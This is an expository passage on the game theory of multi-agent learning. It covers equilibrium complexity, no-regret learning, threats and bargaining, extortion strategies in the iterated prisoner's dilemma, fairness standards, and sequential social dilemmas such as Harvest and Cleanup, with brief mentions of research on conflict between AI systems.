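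We can find an equilibrium by linear programming if two agents are pure opponents, and by picking the highest payoff in the table if they are a team. No efficient method is known for two-agent games in general, even with payoff tables of the same size. Learning is also a computation, so if a computer can't find an equilibrium in reasonable time, agents can't reliably learn their way to one either. The result concerns the worst case as tables grow, so it doesn't mean that typical games are hard. It is also irrelevant to the helping game, whose equilibrium anyone can find in a few seconds.

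Zero-sum games lose their advantage once there is a third agent. We can turn any two-agent game into a zero-sum game by adding a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the total of the other two. In the helping game, the bystander would lose 4 whenever both neighbours helped. The original agents keep the same choices and payoffs, so the equilibria are the same and just as hard to find. This is a good objection to the claim that zero-sum games are easier in general, but it doesn't show that pure conflict is as hard as mixed motives. The two original agents still have mixed motives towards each other, and the new game is zero-sum only because the bystander's payoff cancels out theirs.

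### Learning rules that cannot reach equilibrium

Long before the PPAD result, economists had found that familiar learning rules fail to reach equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, traced these failures to missing information. They call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent can adjust its strategy using everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not the other agents' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The proof covers smooth rules in continuous time and requires the equilibrium to be stable, so that agents return to it after a small disturbance.

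One of their examples has three agents with two actions each. The first agent succeeds if its action differs from the second's, the second if its action differs from the third's, and the third if its action differs from the first's. If all three choose the same action, they all fail. Otherwise exactly two succeed, so the agents share an interest in not all choosing the same action but compete over which one fails. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses each action with probability 1/2.

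Suppose the third agent's payoffs change slightly, so that in the new equilibrium the first agent plays its first action with probability 0.52 while the others stay at 1/2. A rule that converges must leave the first agent at rest there. But the first agent's own payoffs haven't changed, and its rule can't use the third agent's, so with the others at 1/2 it must also stay at 0.52 in the original game, where its equilibrium probability is 0.5. The same argument applies to the other two agents. No agent therefore corrects its own deviation, and the original equilibrium can't be stable. The matrix that describes small disturbances has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts, which stability would require.

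The exceptions show why learning is easier when interests are fully opposed or fully aligned. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can converge in two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, and suggest that in these games an agent's own payoffs reveal the other's. An agent that knows its opponent's interests are fully opposed to its own can work out the opponent's payoffs by reversing the sign of its own. With mixed motives, it can't infer the other's payoffs this way. Games that agents can solve by repeatedly ruling out inferior actions are another exception. The helping game is one of these, and learners reach its equilibrium easily, but that equilibrium is a poor one.

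The impossibility result is weaker when agents can use randomness and memory. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that uncoupled agents that experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach an equilibrium in fixed actions whenever one exists. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, apart from some of the smallest cases, no simple rule can do this in every game that has such an equilibrium and three or more players. It also proves that simple rules succeed in most of these games when the number of players is large enough, so a rule can succeed often without being guaranteed to succeed in every game.

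In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped the condition that rules be uncoupled. They found a game with two agents and three actions each in which no deterministic rule of the usual continuous kind converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point, even if the agents know each other's payoffs. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. To converge, a rule would have to move strategies steadily towards that loop from every starting point, and so continuously shrink the set of all possible strategies onto it. That is impossible because the loop has a hole and the set of all strategies doesn't. This obstacle can't arise in a two-agent zero-sum game, where any mixture of two equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, so the set of equilibria has no hole.

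Games with a loop of equilibria are rare, and almost any small change to the payoffs destroys the loop. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), extends the result to a range of nearby games and to approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than about 0.09 by changing its strategy, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The extension requires the stronger assumption that learning stops at every approximate equilibrium.

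For games without such coincidences, convergent rules exist. One of them picks an equilibrium and moves everyone straight towards it, but this is hardly learning, because the agents have to solve the game before taking the first step. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that this computational difficulty is unavoidable: if a rule converges in all games and each of its steps is quick to compute, then all PPAD problems have efficient solutions. They proved this for two families of rules. The general conjecture is open, and they give reasons why the usual proof methods are unlikely to settle it.

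### Learning without regret

Nash equilibrium may be the wrong outcome to expect from learning agents. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose describing a game by the sets of strategies among which learning eventually circulates. An older alternative is correlated equilibrium, in which a device such as a traffic light recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by disobeying after seeing its recommendation. If the friends in Bach or Stravinsky toss a coin to choose a concert, neither wants to go to the other concert alone, and their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5.

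A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by deciding, before it sees any recommendation, to play one fixed action throughout. For games given by a single payoff table, linear programming finds equilibria of both kinds efficiently. Agents can also approach the coarse kind by learning independently. An agent's regret after T rounds is the payoff it would have had from the best fixed action, given what the others did, minus the payoff it actually had. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. If all agents learn this way, the distribution of joint actions they have played approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

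Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half-jokingly, that coordination seems to follow a conservation law, so it must appear in either the equilibrium or the learning rule. No-regret learning is still a serious response to the impossibility theorems because it works in all finite games and doesn't require agents to know each other's payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, it also brings each agent's average payoff to the value that von Neumann's theorem guarantees. But Milionis and colleagues point out that even in these games, the agents' current strategies may cycle or behave chaotically while their average payoffs approach that value.

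With mixed motives, the guarantee is a weak guide to how well the agents do. In Chicken, suppose the drivers crash in a third of all rounds, the first goes ahead while the second yields in another third, and they swap roles in the rest. Each averages 4/3. A driver that always yielded would also average 4/3, and one that always went ahead would average 1, so neither has any regret. The pattern is also a correlated equilibrium. Yet both drivers would average 2 if they took turns going ahead.

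In the helping game, the guarantee rules out lasting cooperation, because an agent can meet it only if it helps in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero. Suppose the neighbours help each other for 100 rounds. Each receives 200, but would have received 300 by refusing every time if the other had kept on helping, so each has a regret of 100. This calculation holds the other agent's past actions fixed, so it ignores the possibility that the neighbour helped only because the agent did.

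### Games in which the situation changes

In Markov games, where actions also change the agents' shared situation, even correlated equilibria can be hard to find, depending on the kind of policy. In a stationary Markov policy, the probabilities of the agents' actions depend only on the current state, so they are the same every time the neighbours' road is blocked, for example. By 2023, researchers had shown that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in such policies is PPAD-hard for two agents with general payoffs.

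The earlier proofs used games in which the agents took turns controlling what happened next. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when one agent controls all changes of state and each agent has only two actions. Both agents' actions must still affect the rewards. In such a game between the neighbours, only the first one's refusals could block the road.

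In these games, fictitious play, in which each agent replies to the other's average past behaviour, converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium if the agents are pure opponents or have identical interests. With general payoffs, it is hard to find even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker kind. The rules about who controls the state are the same in all cases, so the difference comes from the payoffs. The comparison is imperfect because a proof that fictitious play eventually converges doesn't show that it converges quickly. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where proofs of convergence to Nash equilibrium mainly cover two-player conflict, potential games and teams that face a common adversary.

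Agents can avoid some of this difficulty with richer policies. Farina and colleagues note that no-regret learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently if one agent controls the state and the agents can draw a shared random number at the start. Policies that vary with time also make finding such an equilibrium tractable in general Markov games. However, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) reports that achieving no-regret learning independently is PPAD-hard in general-sum Markov games with a fixed number of steps, and *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the known obstacles are statistical as well as computational.

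### Which equilibrium, and whose

Even if learning converges, the agents may end up in an equilibrium that both like less than another. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. If the other hunter chooses the stag with probability q, choosing the stag yields 3q − 2 more on average than choosing hares, so it is better only when q is above 2/3. Two learners that each start with a 1/2 probability of choosing the stag will both end up hunting hares. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learning generally tends to favour the equilibrium that is safer when agents are uncertain about each other over the one with higher payoffs.

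Repetition gives agents better equilibria but doesn't ensure that they find them. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of selfish learners in a repeated game where helping lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 2. The learners could respond to the previous round, and mutual cooperation was among the possible equilibria. About 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended with neither player helping. These learners tried small random changes to their strategies and kept those that raised their own payoffs, so the 6% figure doesn't apply to all learning methods.

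Teams also have to select among equilibria, as in pure coordination games, but any convention solves the problem for them because no member has a reason to object.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the choice also decides who gets more. If both agents start by choosing each option with probability 1/2 and follow their gradients at the same learning rate, the row agent moves towards Bach twice as fast as the column agent moves towards Stravinsky. The column agent soon does better by following, and they settle on Bach. If the column agent learns four times as fast as before, they settle on Stravinsky. Learning speed decides the outcome, even though it has nothing to do with fairness or efficiency. Unlike a team member, each agent would therefore benefit from moving towards its own favourite faster than the other does.

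Planning is also hard for teams when each member sees only part of the situation. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best plan for such a team over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means no efficient algorithm can solve every case. This is a stronger result than PPAD-hardness, which rests on the unproved belief that PPAD problems have no shortcut. The two results concern different tasks, finding the best plan and finding any equilibrium, but they show that cooperation can be hard even when interests don't diverge. Hidden information can make a team's problem harder than a mixed-motive game that both agents can see in full.

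When two agents with a full view of the game are pure opponents or pure partners, each can infer the other's interests from its own payoffs, and there are efficient ways to find an equilibrium from the payoff table. When their interests are only partly shared, neither agent can make that inference, and no known efficient method works for all such games. Better algorithms might reduce that difficulty in practice, but they wouldn't help in the one-shot helping game, where each agent quickly learns its best action and both end up with nothing.

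## The theory of threats and bargaining

Neighbours can make their help depend on how the other behaves only if they meet repeatedly, because then each can threaten to stop helping. A threat is a readiness to lower another agent's payoff unless that agent complies. Threats can make helping worthwhile for selfish agents, but an agent can also use them to take most of what the help produces.

### Threatening to stop helping

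In the repeated helping game, the threat to stop helping for good after one refusal can keep both neighbours helping if the discount factor γ is at least 1/3. Carrying out the threat requires no sacrifice within a round, because an agent that expects no help does best by giving none. But both neighbours would gain by forgetting the refusal and starting again, and if each expects the other to forgive, the threat no longer deters. The threat also means that one mistake can end cooperation for good. If there is a 1% chance in each round that one neighbour mistakes help for a refusal, this happens after 100 rounds on average. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering from advanced AI, lists such mistaken punishments among the possible causes of conflict between AI systems.

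The same threat can support unequal arrangements. Suppose the first neighbour helps every second round, the second helps every round, and both stop for good if either departs from this pattern. The first then averages 2.5 per round and the second 0.5. The second still does better than if neither helped, so it will go along if it is patient enough. It is most tempted to refuse in a round when both are due to help, because it can take 3 at once and avoid its loss in the next round. It resists only if γ is at least about 0.77, so it needs much more patience than it would under equal terms.

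According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any division of the possible payoffs that gives each at least what it can guarantee itself (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, 2021). In the helping game, each neighbour can guarantee itself 0, so the most lopsided divisions give one neighbour almost 8/3 per round and the other almost nothing. Repetition makes help possible, but it also creates many equilibria, and the neighbours may disagree about which one to play.

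The power to harm widens the range further. Suppose only the first neighbour can help, and when it does, it loses the usual 1 and the second gains the usual 3. The second has no help to withdraw, but it can make the first lose 2 by losing 0.5 itself. If it does this after every refusal, the first does better to help and lose 1 than to refuse and lose 2. The second has a reason to carry out the threat if the first would otherwise stop helping, because it loses 0.5 once and keeps gaining 3 in every later round. The threat produces help that would not otherwise have occurred and raises their combined gain from 0 to 2 per round. But the second gets 3 and the first gets −1, which is less than the first had when neither could affect the other.

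### How much a threat can take

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) propose which of the many possible divisions two agents should agree on when they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. They write every pair of payoffs (a, b) as the sum of two parts. In the team part, each agent gets the average, (a + b)/2. In the zero-sum part, the first agent gets (a − b)/2 and the second gets (b − a)/2.

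The agents then choose the outcome with the highest team payoff and share it equally, except that the stronger agent receives an extra amount equal to the value of the zero-sum half. That value is what the stronger agent could guarantee itself if each agent cared only about doing better than the other.

In the helping game, the highest team payoff is 2. In the zero-sum half, helping always lowers the helper's payoff by 2, so neither would help and the value is 0. The neighbours therefore help each other, and neither pays the other. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), a longer paper by Kalai and Kalai, includes a game in which only one player can help, again losing 1 while the other gains 3. The highest team payoff is 1 and the zero-sum value is again 0. The helper loses 1 by helping and receives a payment of 2, so both players end up with 1.

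The answer changes when one agent can do more damage than it suffers. Suppose player 1 alone chooses between Trade and Harm.

| Player 1's choice | Payoffs | Team half | Zero-sum half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Harm | -1, -5 | -3, -3 | 2, -2 |

The highest team payoff is 2, from Trade. In the zero-sum half, player 1 does best by choosing Harm, so the value is also 2. The division is therefore (2 + 2, 2 − 2) = (4, 0). Player 1 chooses Trade rather than Harm, and player 2 pays it 2. We can check this division by starting from the threat. Harm would leave the players with −1 and −5, a total of −6, while Trade gives a total of 4, which is 10 more. If they share that gain equally, each gets 5 more than under Harm, so they end up with 4 and 0.

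If Harm were impossible, the players would trade and keep 2 each. The option to harm adds nothing to the total, but it moves 2 from player 2 to player 1. More generally, if Harm lowers player 1's payoff by c and player 2's by a larger amount d, compared with Trade, player 1 ends up with 2 + (d − c)/2. Here c is 3 and d is 7. If Harm left player 2 with −9 instead of −5, player 1 would get 6 and player 2 would get −2. Player 1 therefore has a reason to use resources to make its threats less damaging to itself or more damaging to player 2, and player 2 has a reason to use resources to protect itself, although neither makes trade more productive.

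Two equally strong threats cancel out. *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) gives an example in which each side would get −2 if both carried out their threats, and they would have 4 to share if they cooperated. The difference between the threat payoffs is zero, so each side gets 2, with no side payment. The weaker side in an unequal relationship could therefore protect itself by acquiring a threat of its own, but a breakdown in bargaining would then hurt both sides.

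A threat may also be just ordinary competition. Kalai and Kalai describe two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. By agreement, the first works alone at the beach, earns $600, and pays $160 to the second, who earns $80 at the airport. This leaves them with $440 and $240, each $140 better off than when they compete. If they couldn't make side payments, they could toss a coin for the beach, but they would average only $420 and $140.

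Kalai and Kalai prove that their division is the only one that satisfies five conditions, one of which is that an agent never loses by having an extra action. They consider it natural for an arbitrator to reward agents for revealing more options, since this helps achieve the highest total. That is a good reason to reward a vendor for knowing of a second beach, but a poor reason to reward player 1 for Harm, which can only reduce the total. The division is better understood as an estimate of what agents can extract with threats than as a standard of fairness.

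Trade or Harm is a common-interest game by Schelling's test, because both players prefer Trade. It becomes mixed only when player 2 can pay, since the players then disagree about the payment. With payment, the game is a numerical version of Schelling's example of the team member who threatens sabotage. In a zero-sum game, the team half is the same for every outcome, so no agreement can benefit both agents. If two agents always receive identical payoffs, the zero-sum half is zero, so neither can hurt the other more than itself. A threat can therefore be profitable only if the team half varies between outcomes and the zero-sum half is not zero, which supports the claim that mixed motives require skills that neither contests nor teams exercise.

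With more than two agents, groups can also make threats. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, measure a group's power by the value of a zero-sum game between that group and everyone else. They estimate the result from a sample, because twelve agents can form 4,095 groups. They also consider two natural ways to extend the calculation to Markov games. The two extensions always agree for two agents but can disagree for three, so it isn't clear which division threats should lead to. In Ray and Vohra's (2024) theory, by contrast, what a group could get on its own limits which bargains are acceptable, but the agents don't subtract it from their payoffs before they divide the gains.

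### When to believe a threat

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his earlier bargaining theory to include threats. In his model, each player first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if bargaining fails. The players then bargain from the payoffs those threats would produce, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the bargain. When side payments are possible, his solution is the same as Kalai and Kalai's, so it also gives (4, 0) in Trade or Harm.

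That result depends on the assumption that player 1 must carry out its threat. If player 2 refuses to pay, Harm gives player 1 −1 and Trade gives it 2. Player 1 would get 3 less by carrying out the threat than by trading, so it would trade if it were free to reconsider. If player 2 foresees this, it has no reason to pay. Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, propose a standard that ignores such threats. An outcome meets the standard if each player does at least as well as it could if the other player always responded in that other player's own interest. Trade is in player 1's interest, so the standard selects Trade with no payment. The two theories' payoffs differ by 2 units per player because the theories make different assumptions about whether player 1 can commit to its threat.

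Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how a bargainer can strengthen his position by giving up a choice. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If the buyer just announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see that he won't agree to it.

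Player 1 could do the same by betting 4 that it won't trade without payment. If player 2 then refused to pay, player 1 would get 2 − 4 = −2 from Trade and −1 from Harm, so it would choose Harm. But an agent that can bind itself this firmly could demand more than 2. Harm would reduce player 2's payoff by 7, so player 2 would rather pay any amount less than 7. The division of (4, 0) therefore depends on player 2 being able to hold out as well.

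Schelling saw several limits to such commitments. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to negotiate. The other side must also know about the commitment, and this can favour the side with less information. If only one side can receive messages, the side that cannot receive them can commit without any risk of first learning that it is too late. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between AI systems and people, makes a related argument about prediction. It suggests that if a machine can predict a person perfectly but is opaque to that person, the person may gain, because only the person can make commitments that the other side can verify.

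Repetition can also make a threat credible when carrying it out would hurt the player who makes it. Suppose that in every round player 2 decides whether to pay 2, and player 1 then chooses Trade or Harm. Suppose also that player 2 never pays again if player 1 lets a refusal go unpunished. Punishing a refusal lowers player 1's payoff by 3 in that round but preserves a payment of 2 in every later round. With discount factor γ, this is worthwhile if 2γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 3, which means γ ≥ 0.6. Player 1 would then carry out the threat, so player 2 does better to pay. But in another equilibrium player 2 never pays and player 1 never harms, so whether the threat works depends on which equilibrium the players expect.

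Abreu and Pearce argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original model. *Bargaining, Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games* (2007) shows how a reputation for stubbornness could select one equilibrium. In its model, there is a small chance that an agent is a stubborn type, which follows a fixed plan whether or not the plan benefits it. Ordinary agents begin by imitating such types, and each waits for the other to give in. An agent can secure almost its full share under Nash's theory by demanding that share in every round, accepting nothing less, and carrying out Nash's threat while it waits. This is a serious answer to the objection that nobody would believe a threat to choose Harm, but it requires both agents to know what the stubborn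 types might be, which is a strong assumption for two programs trained separately.

Commitment becomes dangerous when both sides can use it. Schelling imagines two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one, much like the drivers in Chicken. If one driver can visibly bind itself to insist, the other yields, and the payoffs are 3 and 1. But each driver may have to decide whether to bind itself before learning what the other has done. A driver that hasn't bound itself then yields to one that has, and if neither has, both yield. Choosing whether to commit is therefore another game of Chicken with the same payoffs. In the equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each binds itself with probability 1/2. They crash one time in four and average 1.5 each, compared with 2 if neither could commit and both yielded.

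The Center on Long-Term Risk lists such incompatible commitments as another possible cause of conflict between AI systems. It adds that two agents may disagree about whether a threat is credible. If the target wrongly thinks the threat is a bluff, the threatener will carry it out even though both would have preferred a bargain. Greater intelligence may not prevent this, because each agent has a reason to hide the information the other would need.

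While working at the Center, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann proposed a way to make such failures less harmful. An agent could adopt a surrogate goal, such as making sure that nobody presses a certain harmless button, and care about it as much as about what a threat would normally target. Player 1 would then threaten to press the button instead of choosing Harm. If player 2 had committed to never paying and player 1 to always carrying out its threats, the only result would be a pressed button. Player 2 would still have to pay if it gave in. The method works only if both players treat the surrogate goal just as they would have treated the real one, and its formal version assumes that each can see how the other makes decisions.

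### Extortion by rationing help

An agent with no power to harm others can also extort them by rationing its help. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012) that one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy sets this relation so that the other player's best reply gives the extorter the larger share of the gains.

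In the helping game, suppose the extorter helps with probability 0.6 after its neighbour has helped, and never after its neighbour has refused. If the neighbour helps in a share q of all rounds, the extorter helps in a share 0.6q. The neighbour loses q by helping and gains 3 × 0.6q = 1.8q from the extorter's help, so it averages 0.8q. The extorter averages 3q − 0.6q = 2.4q. The extorter always gets three times as much as its neighbour, and both payoffs rise with q. The neighbour's best reply is therefore to help in every round, which gives the extorter 2.4 and the neighbour 0.8.

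These are long-run averages. If the neighbour discounts the future, helping lowers its payoff by 1 now and raises it by 1.8 on average in the next round, so helping is worthwhile only if γ is at least 5/9. Against a player that copies the neighbour's last action, γ would need to be only at least 1/3. Extortion also reduces the total, since the players share 3.2 per round instead of the 4 they would get from mutual help. As the extorter lowers its probability of returning help from 1 towards 1/3, its payoff rises from 2 towards 8/3 and its neighbour's falls from 2 towards 0, the most unequal division the folk theorem allows.

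An independent learner is especially vulnerable to extortion. It assumes that its environment is fixed, which is correct here because the extorter's strategy doesn't change. Helping more often increases the learner's reward, so it learns to help every time, and the better it learns, the more the extorter gets. Press and Dyson observed that a player who understands what the extorter is doing faces something closer to an ultimatum, because it can refuse to help until the terms improve. By refusing, it loses 0.8 per round while the extorter loses 2.4, so it may have the stronger position if the extorter can adapt.

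Extortion is less successful when extorters often meet each other. If two extorters each help only in response to help, and then with probability 0.6, helping eventually stops and both get 0 in the long run. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary Instability of Zero-Determinant Strategies Demonstrates That Winning Is Not Everything*, argued for this reason that extortion can't remain common in a population where successful strategies spread. They allowed an exception for extorters that recognise and cooperate with each other, but expected other strategies to evolve ways to defeat this recognition.

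Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013), in *From Extortion to Generosity*, found that evolution favours generous strategies instead. Suppose a generous agent always helps after the other agent helps, and helps with probability 0.4 after the other refuses. Two such agents end up helping in every round. When a generous agent meets the extorter, it helps in 62.5% of rounds and the extorter helps in 37.5%. The next table gives the row agent's average payoff in each pairing.

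| Row agent's average payoff | Against a generous agent | Against an extorter |
|---|---|---|
| Generous agent | 2 | 0.5 |
| Extorter | 1.5 | 0 |

The extorter beats the generous agent by 1.5 to 0.5 when they meet. But an agent earns more by being generous, whichever partner it has. In a population of more than four agents where every pair meets equally often, the generous agents earn more on average than the extorters, however many extorters there are. If there are only two agents, the extorter earns more. Stewart and Plotkin likewise found that generous strategies succeed in all but the smallest populations.

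These results are good evidence that extortion would not take over a large population. They apply less to a single learner facing an extorter whose strategy never changes, because no successful rival replaces the extorter and the learner's best reply is still to help in every round. Simulations could test whether agents that adapt to each other's learning fall into mutual extortion.

### Bargaining over rival fair outcomes

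In the helping game, most ideas of fairness support the same bargain, (2, 2), because it is equal and gives the highest total. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, these ideas conflict. Suppose the friends attend Bach together in a share s of rounds and Stravinsky together in the rest. Their average payoffs are 2 + 2s and 2 − s, and by the folk theorem any s can be an equilibrium if the friends are patient enough. Stastny and colleagues compare four standards for choosing among such bargains. The results below assume that both friends get 0 if they fail to agree.

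| Standard | What it asks for | Bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains that are equal fractions of each agent's largest possible gain | 3, 1.5 |
| Egalitarian | The largest gain for the agent that gains less | 2, 2 |
| Utilitarian | The largest total | 4, 1 |

Nash's product is (2 + 2s)(2 − s) = 4 + 2s − 2s², which is highest at s = 1/2, so the friends take turns. They would always go to Stravinsky under the egalitarian standard and always to Bach under the utilitarian one.

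Reasonable designers can choose different standards, because none has every attractive property. Nash's bargain stays the same if we measure one agent's payoffs in different units, but the egalitarian bargain can change. If we double all the column agent's payoffs, the egalitarian bargain changes from always attending Stravinsky to taking turns. The egalitarian standard therefore requires a common scale for the two agents' payoffs, which two companies that write their own agents' reward functions may not have. But it never makes an agent worse off when there is more to share, while Nash's standard can.

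Agents may also agree on a standard of fairness and still disagree about what would happen without a bargain. If each agent measures its gain from the payoff it can guarantee itself (4/3 for the row agent and 2/3 for the column agent), the egalitarian bargain moves from (2, 2) to about (2.4, 1.8). So a threat that changes the disagreement payoffs can change even a bargain that both agents consider fair.

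Stastny and colleagues call a game a mixed-motive coordination problem if different equilibria are best by different standards, and agents that follow different standards get an inferior outcome. The ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma isn't such a problem. Stastny and colleagues compare trained systems with Schelling's bargainers. A system trained towards one standard is in effect committed to it, even if its designer never thought of the standard as a bargaining position, and two such commitments may be incompatible.

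One possible remedy is for agents to accept several bargains. In a protocol that Stastny and colleagues tested, each agent announces which standards it accepts. If the agents have any standards in common, they choose one of those at random. Otherwise, each follows its own default policy. The next table shows some of the results for repeated Bach or Stravinsky when the standards are the largest total payoff and nearly equal shares.

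| Row agent's and column agent's payoffs | Accept either | Insist on equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Insist on the largest total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents accept either standard, the row agent averages 3 and the column agent 1.5. But the row agent can then raise its payoff to 4 by insisting on the largest total, and the column agent can raise its own to 2 by insisting on equal shares. If both insist, they get nothing. The payoffs have the same pattern as Chicken, so the protocol moves the conflict from choosing a concert to choosing which bargains to accept. Against a partner that insists, an agent that accepts either standard still gets something, 2 for the row agent or 1 for the column agent.

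The same protocol works perfectly in pure coordination. An agent that accepts either match always gets 1, whatever its partner announces, so it never has a reason to insist. The two games have the same number of agents and actions and allow the same messages, but a partner can exploit an agent's flexibility only in the game with partly shared interests. This is strong evidence that partly shared interests themselves make coordination harder, although it comes from a small game with only two standards to choose from.

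Side payments could settle this dispute. Attending Bach gives the friends a total payoff of 5, and the zero-sum half of the game has a value of 0, so by Kalai and Kalai's method they always attend Bach and the row agent pays the column agent 1.5 each time. Both then average 2.5. This requires a currency that both value equally and some way to make the row agent pay after the concert.

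## Simulations of agents that learn independently

In the helping game, each neighbour helps or refuses with a single action, and a table lists what every combination is worth. In most real situations, cooperation takes many steps, its benefits come later, and nobody labels actions as cooperation or defection in advance. Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas in 2017 to study learning under these conditions. In these games, cooperation and defection are whole policies, such as harvesting a field with restraint or stripping it bare. According to *Coopetition-Gym v1*, their work introduced Gathering, which extends the prisoner's dilemma over time, and Wolfpack, which does the same for the stag hunt.

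### From a payoff table to a shared world

A Markov game has no ready-made table of payoffs for cooperating and defecting, so researchers construct one by training policies, sorting them into cooperative and defecting ones, and recording the average total rewards when they play each other. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma. Each agent must get more from mutual cooperation than it would get from mutual defection, from cooperating alone, or from taking turns exploiting the other. The game must also involve greed, where an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, or fear, where it loses by cooperating with a defector. The helping game involves both, while the stag hunt involves only fear.

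Bach or Stravinsky doesn't fit this definition, because neither concert is the cooperative choice. Most results from sequential social dilemmas are therefore about the temptation to exploit others, not about disagreements over which fair outcome to choose.

In Harvest, agents collect apples on a grid, and each apple is worth 1. In the version McKee and colleagues used, the apples grow in patches. A picked apple grows back sooner if more apples remain around it, but an empty patch never recovers. Suppose five agents share a patch with one apple left, and leaving it would produce four apples over the rest of the episode. An agent that takes the apple gets 1, but if everyone leaves it, each can expect only 0.8. Each agent is therefore tempted to take it, even though the group would lose three apples. With three agents, each could expect 1.33 by waiting and would do better to wait if the others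 did too.

In Harvest, own control favours taking the apple, and partner control makes each agent depend on the others' restraint. Joint control matters because restraint is wasted if another agent takes the apple a moment later. Actions have all these effects by changing the state of the patch, so most of the loss comes long after the action that caused it.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard, but more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Pollution builds up over time, and beyond a certain level no apples grow. To clean the river, an agent has to leave the orchard, where it could be picking apples for reward. Partner control is large here, because one agent's cleaning makes apples grow for whoever is in the orchard. There is also joint control, because the agents have to divide the work so that some clean while others pick. Each agent sees only the squares around it, so a picker may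 see new apples without seeing who cleaned the river.

### A weapon that did not become a threat

McKee and colleagues also gave every agent a beam that reduces its user's reward by 1 and its target's by 50. In Trade or Harm, by comparison, player 1 has to lose 3 to make player 2 lose 7. An agent that fired at whoever took the last apple in a patch would lose little and could give the others a strong reason to stop before the last apple.

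In this experiment, populations of 30 agents played in groups of five and had different target angles for sharing reward. The equality score in the table is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | Harvest, collective reward | Harvest, equality | Cleanup, collective reward | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | -10 | 0.16 |
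| Prosocial (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed (average 75°) | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

At the start of training, the selfish agents fired the beam so often that their rewards were negative. They soon learned to stop, and their rewards rose, but they never learned to cooperate or to use the beam to their advantage. In Harvest they couldn't reliably preserve the patches, and in Cleanup they didn't keep the river clean enough to earn any reward.

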